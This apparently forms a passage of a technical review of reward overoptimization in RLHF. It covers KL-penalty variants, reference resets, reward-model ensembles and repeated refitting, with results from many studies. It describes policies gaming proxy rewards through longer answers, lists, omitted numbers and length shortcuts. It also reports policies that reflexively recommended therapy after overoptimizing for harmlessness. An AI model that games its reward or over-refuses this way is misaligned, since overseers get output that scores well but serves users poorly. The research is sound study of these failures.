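Subtracting log(π/π_ref) from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019, gives the correct gradient for the KL penalty on average when the policy trains on its own fresh outputs. Putting the same quantity in the loss gives an average gradient of zero, because differentiating it only adjusts the probabilities of tokens already sampled, and those adjustments cancel out on average since probabilities must add up to 1. Shah and colleagues found that the remaining noise could make training unstable. Subtracting the lower-variance estimate from the reward made training collapse.

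GRPO usually puts the lower-variance estimate in the loss. Training was stable with this version, but its push is not that of the stated penalty. For the next token, the average gradient is

−Σ π_ref × ∇ log π

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters. This is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two models swapped. It resembles the likelihood loss that Paulus and colleagues used for summaries in 2017, so a policy that has found a rare trick for raising its score would meet much less resistance than under the stated penalty.

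In Shah and colleagues' experiments on math problems, policies trained with the correct gradient did better on both the training task and other tasks. The rewards came from automatic checks, so the experiments do not show which version best protects a learned reward. But they are a reason not to assume that all sweeps of "the KL penalty" test the same thing. Liu and colleagues, for example, put their KL term in the loss, so their negative result may not apply to the penalty that OpenAI introduced for language models.

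### Moving the reference model

A fixed reference restricts the policy even where the reward model is accurate. Ackermann and colleagues tested reference resets, which make the current policy the new reference after a set number of training steps. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The table shows how often the gold-standard model preferred the trained models' summaries to the reference summaries.

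| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, resetting the reference only weakens the penalty. If each stage of training reaches its best policy, i stages with penalty weight β produce the same policy as a fixed reference with weight β/i. So in the earlier example of a bad output that scores 5, four stages with a moving reference and β = 1 had the same effect as a fixed reference with β = 0.25.

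The researchers could not reproduce the benefit by weakening the penalty. For the Pythia 1B policy, resets led to a higher gold reward than any fixed penalty weight they tried. Unlike in the 2022 test, the gold reward therefore depended on the path the policy took during training, not only on how far it moved.

Ackermann and colleagues think the key factor is the long training between resets. Each stage began with a burst of large changes. After the reward leveled off, the policy settled into a region where small changes to its parameters hardly affected its score, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current outputs. They argue that real quality changes gradually between similar responses, so a narrow spike in the proxy reward is probably an error, and a policy on a broad plateau is less likely to be exploiting such an error.

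They then aimed for such plateaus directly, by training the policy on

average proxy reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

where the gradient measures how steeply the proxy reward changes with the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the term. This is the gradient regularization in the GSM8K table, where it beat the KL penalty in every column without holding the policy near its starting point. On the instruction-following task, it raised the 3B policy's win rate to 59.2%, compared with 52.8% for the KL penalty and 49.2% for resets.

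The argument does not cover broad errors. For example, a reward model that gives 0.01 points for every extra word has no spike to avoid. The researchers acknowledge that their method could even steer a policy toward a flat region where the reward model is wrong, though they did not see this happen.

### Caution in an earlier stage of training

Developers often train a policy in two stages, first on a fixed set of comparisons and then against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more cautious first stage makes the second stage less safe.

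Their first stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy at three levels of a DPO setting that works like the weight of a KL penalty. They then trained each version further against the average score of three reward models, using accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward. Their measure of accumulated exploitation was 31.1 at the least cautious level, 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the most cautious. They suggest that caution makes a policy's responses less varied, and that further training then concentrates on responses the reward models disagree about.

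The evidence is weak. Three numbers fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The measure includes only moments when the proxy reward had grown more than the true reward, relative to their starting values, but for most of the training the true reward had grown more. In one run the difference reached −3 million, probably because the researchers had divided by a starting value close to zero. Responses after the first stage were almost equally varied at all three levels, and the proof in the appendix implies that caution increases variety, which contradicts the proposed explanation. The second stage had its own penalty, which Sahoo and colleagues made stronger for the more cautious policies, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the first stage.

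### How many comparisons a KL budget requires

Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias instead calculated the most that a given number of comparisons could improve a policy.

In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A policy has M comparisons to learn from and may move at most K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain can then be no more than

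σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit has two parts. First, moving K nats away from a normal distribution of rewards can raise the average by at most σ√(2K), however good the information is. This matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, where the gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. The second part comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the policy has no information about the rest. At best, it can choose the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

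Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the gain is limited by the data rather than the distance. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p is 1%, the data limit with 100,000 comparisons is 7.6 nats, and the largest possible gain is 3.9σ. A million comparisons raise these only to 9.9 nats and 4.4σ. Doubling the original budget to 15.2 nats would take about 200 million comparisons.

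The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the experiments measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with up to 8,192 responses. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Results were similar when sampled responses were reweighted to approximate the best policy under a KL penalty, and when added noise changed a third of the labels.

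The experiments are good evidence that returns to more comparisons diminish very quickly. They are weaker evidence for the exact formula, since a curve based on log M fit almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%) and slightly better when labels were noisy. The curves were also fitted to the height of the peak, but the advice about budgets depends on where the peak occurs. The theory explains why gains should stop, but not why quality should then fall.

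Aouad and colleagues did not train policies by reinforcement learning or use human labels, and their budgets do not carry over directly to PPO. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward. OpenAI's 2020 summarizers relied on about 65,000 comparisons, which would allow a budget of less than 12 nats even if every response were relevant to every prompt. The summarizers ended 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, yet people still preferred their summaries to the human-written ones.

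The data limit applies however a policy uses the comparisons, so removing the reward model does not avoid it. Consistent with this, Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that true quality also rises and then falls in methods such as DPO, a result that Aouad and colleagues cite.

### Current practice

Whether developers use a KL penalty now depends largely on where the reward comes from. The penalty remains standard with learned reward models, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a typical part of RLHF. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says the penalty limits the damage but calls it a "last-resort hedge", because the policy still maximizes the same faulty score within a smaller region. It argues for correcting the reward instead.

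Lambert lists GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models, both Chinese open-weight families, among those trained without a KL penalty for reasoning and tool use, where a program can often check the result. His team tested a small penalty on TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe has none. Lambert attributes the wider move away from the penalty to checkable rewards being much less prone to overoptimization than reward models.

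These developers still limit how far a policy can move, but they measure the distance from a different model. In large training systems, the copy of the policy that generates responses can lag behind the copy being trained, or give slightly different probabilities because it runs on different software. Over a task with 20 or more steps, these differences add up and can destabilize training. Recent methods therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two copies. This is more like PPO's limit on each update than a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, and it does not stop gradual drift. Shah and colleagues found that an ordinary KL penalty can also stabilize training when the two copies differ.

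Dropping the penalty makes policies worse in ways that a math score does not measure. According to *CARE-RFT* (2026), policies trained without it improved more on a competition math benchmark, because the penalty grows without limit for reasoning steps that the reference model would almost never take. But policies trained with it better preserved factual accuracy and calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Those benefits come from keeping what the pretrained model already does well. That was one reason *Sequence Tutor* used the penalty, before anyone used it to protect a learned reward model.

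## Ensembles of reward models tested against the curves (2022–2026)

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used disagreement among their reward models only to choose which clips people would compare, and the Atari team dropped the ensemble a year later. Researchers then began lowering the reward for outputs that an ensemble's models disagreed about. In experiments with a gold reward model, this penalty removed most or all of the overoptimization. It worked less well in tests with human preference data, because the members of an ensemble often make the same mistakes.

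### A poor guide to errors

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving first tried the older use of ensembles on a language task. They fine-tuned several copies of a 417-million-parameter language model on comparisons of Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 experiment. They gave each copy a different random final layer and randomly chose, for each copy, whether to count each comparison twice or leave it out.

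Their system repeatedly drew 16 comparisons and requested the human label for one of them, until it had 4,096 labels. Choosing the comparison on which the reward models disagreed most was no better than choosing at random, and two other selection rules also failed to help. The system could only choose among existing pairs of summaries, so the experiment may understate the benefit of generating new pairs to label.

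A reward model's prediction of 50% can mean that people are evenly split or that the model has seen too little data. More labels help only with a lack of data, which disagreement between ensemble members is supposed to indicate. To test this, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labelers with a reward model trained on all the comparisons, so that they knew the exact probability behind every label. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in the ranking of errors.

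Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning a reward model takes few labels because the model learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so members that start from the same pretrained model share most of what they have learned. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several language models instead.

They also suggested, but did not test, using uncertainty as a defense. A KL penalty may restrict a policy on tasks that differ greatly from pretraining, whereas a policy that avoided uncertain rewards could change freely where the reward model was reliable.

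### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k of k reward models:

mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

worst case = min(R₁, …, R_k)

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ × variance

The variance is the average squared difference between the members' scores and their mean, and λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an output.

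Suppose three reward models score a good answer and an exploit as follows, with λ = 0.5:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − ½ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.03 | 0.9 | 1.03 |
| Exploit | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 1.60 | 0.3 | 0.16 |

The mean scores the exploit above the good answer because one model's overestimate outweighs the low scores from the other two. The minimum and the variance penalty score the good answer higher. The 2017 system used the mean, so it could reduce the effect of such an error but not reliably stop a policy from exploiting it.

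Taking the minimum, which Amodei and colleagues had suggested in 2016, protects against an exploit as long as at least one member does not overrate it. This method needs no tuning, but it also marks down a good answer if even one member underrates it. The variance penalty works only if λ is large enough. At λ = 0.1, the exploit in the example would still score higher, 1.31 to 1.03.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions or approximations of one formula:

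−β log( average of e^(−R/β) )

With a very large β this equals the mean, and as β approaches zero it becomes the minimum. If the possible scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For β = 1, the formula gives the exploit 0.79 and the good answer 1.03. The variance penalty gives the exploit only 0.16, which is lower than any of the three models' scores. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of those scores could justify such a low value.

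They derive the formula by imagining an adversary who chooses the reward but is penalized for departing from the ensemble's scores. Without the adversary, the Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty gives the opposite rule, β log( average of e^(R/β) ), which favors uncertain outputs and would score the exploit at 2.95, well above its mean score. The argument for caution therefore depends on expecting training to push the policy toward overestimates.

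Hahami and colleagues propose using the KL penalty's weight as β, so that developers would not have to tune λ. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in most of their main reinforcement-learning tests, which would make λ 50, whereas they preferred a λ of 0.5 for best-of-n. The proposal is purely theoretical so far, and it requires the ensemble's variance to measure uncertainty accurately, which Gleave and Irving's results make doubtful.

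### Five proxies and a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' method to open models. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of responses to about 46,000 prompts. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same labels. These proxies differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the training data.

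Human labelers often disagree on a quarter of comparisons or more, so the team also ran experiments with 25% of the labels reversed.

The team first used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With correct labels, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average for a single proxy, and none of the three rules led to overoptimization. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%, and the mean led to some overoptimization, but the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

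Most of this gain came from using several reward models rather than from combining their scores cautiously. With noisy labels, responses chosen by the ensemble's mean score beat those chosen by single reward models 57.8% of the time. The rate was 58.3% when responses were chosen by the minimum score and 58.2% when they were chosen with a variance penalty.

Combining the proxies' scores cautiously mattered more in reinforcement learning with PPO, which moves the policy much farther from its starting point. With the smallest proxies and noisy labels, the mean won 50.8% of comparisons against single proxies, the minimum 57.9% and the variance penalty 59.0%. These figures varied by about 3.5 points depending on which single proxy was used for comparison.

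Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization in PPO but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the remaining overoptimization without a notable loss of gold reward. With a single proxy reward model, preventing overoptimization took a weight of 0.2, which significantly lowered the gold reward. The ensemble with the smaller penalty remained effective when the team extended training from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

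The cautious rules seem to have helped by discouraging outputs that the reward models disagreed about. With noisy labels, the variance of the models' scores grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy was trained on the mean score. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%.

Picking the most accurate proxy would not have given developers the same protection. The proxy with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not lead to overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, while some with lower error did.

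Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles "practically" eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. However, their setup may have favored ensembles because they reversed labels at random. Random reversals add no consistent pattern for every proxy to learn, so the resulting errors are probably easier to cancel than a bias that most human labelers share.

### Members with different pretraining

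Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data to test the suspicion that ensemble members are too similar when they share a pretrained model. The team, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes. The five differed only in their random seed, which determined their starting parameters and the sample of text they saw. The team then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

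On held-out comparisons, the 25 models performed almost identically. For Reddit summaries, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. They differed much more when picking the best of 64 summaries. Two reward models built on the same pretrained model picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two built on different ones.

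Taking a minimum also required a change to the reward models, because only the differences between a Bradley-Terry model's scores matter. If one member's scores were all 100 points higher than the others', that member would not affect the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small training term that pushed the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) addresses the same problem in DPO. Its method takes the minimum over rewards implied by several policies, after subtracting an offset from each.

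The table gives best-of-n results for ensembles of five 3-billion-parameter reward models. Its numbers show how often a larger T5 reward model preferred the chosen response to one from the starting policy.

| Reward | Reddit summaries (n = 64) | Helpful dialogue (n = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretraining, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Same pretraining, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
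| Different pretraining, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Under both scoring rules, ensembles with different pretraining did better than those with shared pretraining, by 1.5 to 2.7 points for Reddit summaries and 0.4 to 1.1 points for dialogue. The minimum did slightly worse than the mean in every case shown here. It did slightly better in one case not shown, Reddit summaries with the smallest reward models.

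Reinforcement learning produced clear overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies roughly to convergence at several KL weights. With 770-million-parameter reward models on the Reddit task, reducing the weight from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the larger model's score from 1.51 to 1.43 for a single reward model and from 1.66 to 1.56 for the mean of an ensemble with shared pretraining. The score rose from 1.85 to 2.04 when the ensemble members had different pretraining. With the smallest reward models, it fell in all three cases.

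Even these curves probably understate the exploitation, because the larger T5 judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models. The same policies showed more exploitation when judged by PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those comparisons.

### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' outputs that the ensembles had failed to prevent, even with different pretraining:

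- In helpful dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, it was about 8% among both preferred and rejected answers.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied from the post. Human labelers had preferred longer summaries and more copying only slightly.
- When the reward was for factual consistency with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that says less has less to get wrong.

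These statistics show that the policies had moved far from the labeled responses despite the ensembles, though they do not measure quality directly, since a list or a long summary can be a good response. On the factual-consistency task, ensembles did little better than single reward models, and varying the pretraining seeds made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models rewarded the same simple strategy of writing short summaries.

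No scoring rule helps in such a case. If the three models in the earlier example scored the exploit at 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1, its mean would be 4.0, its minimum 3.9 and its variance less than 0.01, so all three rules would rank it above the good answer.

According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles can estimate uncertainty well when the choice between answers is close, but they tend to underestimate it far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the word-count example, five straight-line reward models fitted to answers of 50 to 200 words would all slope upward. They would all score a 400-word answer higher than the shorter ones, although none was trained on an answer that long.

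One alternative is to measure how much a response differs from the labeled ones. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the list of numbers, e, in a reward model's last layer before it produces a score. They estimate uncertainty as

b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where M summarizes the last-layer numbers for all the labeled responses and b is a constant. The estimate is low for responses that resemble labeled ones and high for unfamiliar ones, like that of the Gaussian process that Daniel and colleagues used for their robot hand. It also needs only one reward model, whereas an ensemble requires developers to keep several in memory during training.

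In a test with a gold reward model, Zhang and colleagues' uncertainty estimate rose as the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. On Reddit summaries, disagreement among three reward models with 3 billion parameters each did not rise steadily with the gap, nor did disagreement among five. When Zhang and colleagues trained policies on human preferences and penalized uncertain responses, their estimate led to better Reddit summaries than the three-model ensemble in 64% of comparisons and worse ones in 26%. Part of this advantage may come from their larger reward model, which had 7 billion parameters.

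### How many members help

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze how shared errors limit an ensemble that uses the mean. They treat each member's score as the response's true quality, plus an offset for the prompt, plus an error. The simplest version assumes that all scores are on a common scale and that each member's errors average zero over the candidate responses and have the same variance, σ². If the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, the error of the mean of J members has variance

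v = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

With independent errors, this is σ²/J, which shrinks toward zero as the ensemble grows. With correlated errors, it never falls below ρσ². The ensemble is therefore worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent members, as the table shows.

| Average correlation ρ | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members | Unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 4.00 |
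| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |

The guarantee applies to a system that draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. It also assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Apart from the prompt's offset, the ensemble then overrates the chosen response by an average of no more than

√(2v log K)

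The chosen response's true quality is, on average, at most twice this amount below that of the best response among the K.

If ρ is 0.5, five members lower the limit by 23% compared with one, and unlimited members lower it by only 29%. Searching over more responses can cancel this gain, since an unlimited ensemble has the same limit with 1,024 responses as a single reward model has with 32. Coste and colleagues likewise found a noticeable gain from three to four members but usually little difference between four and five.

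Disagreement cannot reveal how serious the shared errors are. With equal prompt offsets, the expected variance among the members' scores is

σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1) / J

As ρ rises, the members disagree less while the error of their mean grows. Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone cannot identify a shared error. If every member adds 2 points to responses with lists, their scores are the same as if lists really made responses 2 points better. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble or further assumptions about the errors. Human judgments of the policy's outputs or an automatic check of correctness could provide such evidence.

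Measured correlations between reward models' errors are high. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models built on three families of language models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies an average correlation of roughly 0.55, at which adding more models could never raise the equivalent number above about 1.8. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because the test measured quality with another reward model, and any noise in that model's scores looks like an error shared by all four.

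Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoided this problem by comparing language-model judges with the majority opinion of 100 people. Nine judges from seven model families classified how pairs of sentences relate, and together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar judges could raise that to at most about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli did not test the judges against a policy trained to exploit them.

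Afrin and Shihab also compared scoring rules on grade-school math problems, using five reward models to choose among 32 answers from a small language model. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of problems and choosing by the minimum gave one on 10.8%, a difference well within chance. Used alone, the five reward models averaged 2.8 percentage points below the full ensemble, with a margin of error almost as large as the difference. The small model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test could not detect modest differences between rules.

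The guarantee is harder to apply to reinforcement learning. It can cover a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors average zero at every step, given everything tried so far. This condition fails when a policy has learned to write lists because every reward model in the ensemble scores them too highly.

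## Repeated refitting tested against the curves (2022–2026)

New human judgments can expose errors that every member of an ensemble shares, but the early evidence for collecting them during training was mixed. Atari agents persistently exploited their reward models only when the models were frozen, while GPT-2 gained a modest and noisy advantage from labels collected during training. Since 2022, tests on language models have mostly favored refitting the reward model on new judgments. Refitting reduces overoptimization but does not eliminate it, and the gains shrink after a few rounds.

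### Weekly retraining at Anthropic

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chatbots with up to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. At each turn of a chat, a model offered crowdworkers two responses, and they picked the more helpful one.

To find out how much optimization a reward model could withstand, the team split its comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. This test can expose errors specific to one half of the data, but not errors that both models learned.

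Bai and colleagues blamed the divergence on a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring responses. About once a week for five weeks, they deployed their latest policies, collected new comparisons, added these to the old ones, and retrained the reward models and policies. They called this "iterated online RLHF", but they collected comparisons in batches and kept the reward model fixed while each policy trained. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they deployed several policies at once.

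Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy to one trained without the weekly data, but it also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled test with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons for each policy. One policy's comparisons all came from the original model, while the other's came in equal parts from the original model, best-of-n sampling (usually with n = 16) and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so its advantage did not come from having more data.

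The weekly policies may not account for all of the improvement, since best-of-n sampling also supplied high-scoring responses. The crowdworkers probably got better at labeling during the project too, which would make later labels better regardless of which responses they covered.

New labels may also become less informative as the policy improves. The final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the original model, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling and 67% of those from the weekly policies.

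More labels of the same kind could not have fixed every problem. Some earlier policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user showed any displeasure, which Bai and colleagues attributed to overoptimizing for harmlessness. To collect harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from that response. The reward model's training data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but almost none of a thoughtful reply several turns into such a conversation. The team reduced the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and recommended having people choose the best response rather than the more harmful one.

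As with the robot hand in front of the camera, refitting could not correct the judges' own mistakes. For example, the crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

### A formula for repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues extended their one-round law to predict what refitting would achieve. As before, d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k with a fresh reward model, each round adds

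(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k))

and the rounds together give

gold reward = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using k rounds instead of one to cover the same total distance d adds β × d × log k to the gold reward. In the invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.4, one round peaks at d ≈ 4.5 with a gold reward of about 1.8. Two rounds that cover the same total distance reach about 3.0.

The policy could then go further, because each round has its own peak after another 4.5 units of distance. Taken literally, the formula makes the peak reward grow in proportion to the number of rounds:

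| Rounds | d at the peak | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 80 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 17.9 | 321 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 44.8 | 2,009 | 17.9 |

The last row would put the average response almost 18 standard deviations above the starting average. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some maximum k, because they expect the one-round law to fail at very short distances. Otherwise, dividing a fixed distance into more and more rounds would produce unlimited reward.

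The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that α and β stay the same in every round, so each new reward model must withstand optimization from the latest policy as well as the first one did from the starting policy. Anthropic's falling accuracy figures suggest that this gets harder as responses improve. The second is that distances add up across rounds. The researchers based this assumption on single training runs, in which d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, but a refitted reward could send the policy in a new direction.

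Even under these assumptions, refitting reduces only the losses in the β term and does not affect regressional Goodhart.

### Four simulated rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated repeated refitting in a setup similar to that of Coste and colleagues. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the proxies had 70 million or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts and the gold model labeled them. The researchers then refit the proxy and trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty had a very small weight, 0.0001. They ran nearly all configurations with eight random seeds.

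After a single round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. After four rounds with the policy restarted each time, it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round whatever choices the researchers made.

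Under the k-round formula, the fourth round would raise the peak as much as the first did. But the simulation is not a strict test of the formula, because its best version reset the policy to its starting point every round instead of adding to the distance already covered.

Wolf and colleagues also tested three ways of using the accumulated comparisons. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. But by the last round the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, and more data reduces overoptimization even without refitting. A single round with 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy would have shown how much of the gain came from the amount of data alone.

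The other two methods kept the reward model's training set at 1,000 comparisons, so they better show the effect of fresh labels. One used only the latest round, and the other sampled equally from all rounds. Both did much better than the first round, so newer comparisons helped even without a larger training set. Sampling from all rounds did slightly better than using only the latest, which suggests that old labels are still somewhat useful.

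Developers could combine the reward models from successive rounds instead of pooling the data. With the smaller proxies, averaging the models' scores or their parameters did not significantly improve on the latest model alone. With the larger proxies, taking the mean or minimum score became much more effective, and by the fourth round both methods performed close to as well as pooling the data. Unlike in most earlier tests, each member of these ensembles learned from a different policy's responses.

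It is unclear whether repeated refitting would eventually stabilize. Wolf and colleagues describe a stable endpoint as a reward model that would not change if developers trained a policy on it, labeled the new policy's outputs and refitted it. A known theorem guarantees that refitting moves steadily toward such a point if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally does not meet that condition, because a slight change in reward can make a very different policy the best one.

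### Starting over or carrying on

Restarting the policy from the original supervised model in every round was the most robust choice. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's policy, it could not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to the loss of variety that comes with prolonged training. Restarted policies, with comparisons sampled in the same way, improved every round. Starting from a point between the old and new policies also led to steady improvement, but badly overoptimized runs did not recover.

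The Atari agents of 2018 trained for 500 rounds and usually recovered when their game scores dropped. Their much shorter rounds may explain the recoveries, because new labels arrived before the agent's behavior consisted mostly of an exploit.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found that continuous refitting can also work for language models. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy, using a larger reward model as a simulated judge. One version collected all its labels on the starting policy's responses and then froze the reward model. Another retrained everything after each 25,600 comparisons, and a third updated the same reward model and policy after every 64 comparisons. With the same number of labels, both refitting versions beat the starting policy more often than the frozen version did.

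A fourth version also measured uncertainty, using 100 small networks attached to one reward model. For each prompt, it drew 16 responses and requested a label for the pair on which the networks' predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched the frozen version's performance with 200,000. Choosing labels by disagreement worked much better here than it did for Gleave and Irving, possibly because their system could only choose among existing pairs. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels, but that extrapolates well beyond their data.

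Frequent refitting did not make training stable by itself. Earlier continuous methods tended to collapse after a certain number of batches. The team prevented this by multiplying each policy update by

p − ½ + ε

where p is the reward model's probability that a response beats its rival, and ε is a small positive constant that slightly favors every sampled response. Since this remedy changes how the policy learns and leaves the reward model alone, the collapse may not have come from exploitation. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that refitting saves labels than that it prevents exploitation.

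### A length shortcut under a frozen reward

Refitting can also work without new human judgments. In inverse reinforcement learning, developers infer a reward from demonstrations of good behavior. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's responses, then rewarded the policy for responses that the classifier labeled as demonstrations. Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiments.

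The classifier used eight features of a response: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another model, five measures of topic, and length. It initially treated length as a sign of a demonstration. When the researchers froze it and trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy that had already learned to imitate the demonstrations, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, compared with 532 for the demonstrations. By the end, the classifier scored a random demonstration above a random policy response only 7.6% of the time.

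When the researchers kept refitting the classifier on recent responses, response length stayed near 648 tokens and the classifier could barely tell the responses from the demonstrations. An overlong response is easy to distinguish from a 532-token demonstration, so refitting removes the advantage of writing at length.

The table shows how often an AI judge preferred each policy's responses to those of the original Qwen2.5 model, ignoring ties.

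| Starting policy | Length among the features? | Frozen classifier | Refitted classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Trained on demonstrations | No | 83.7% | 84.6% |
| Original model | Yes | 67.0% | 72.1% |
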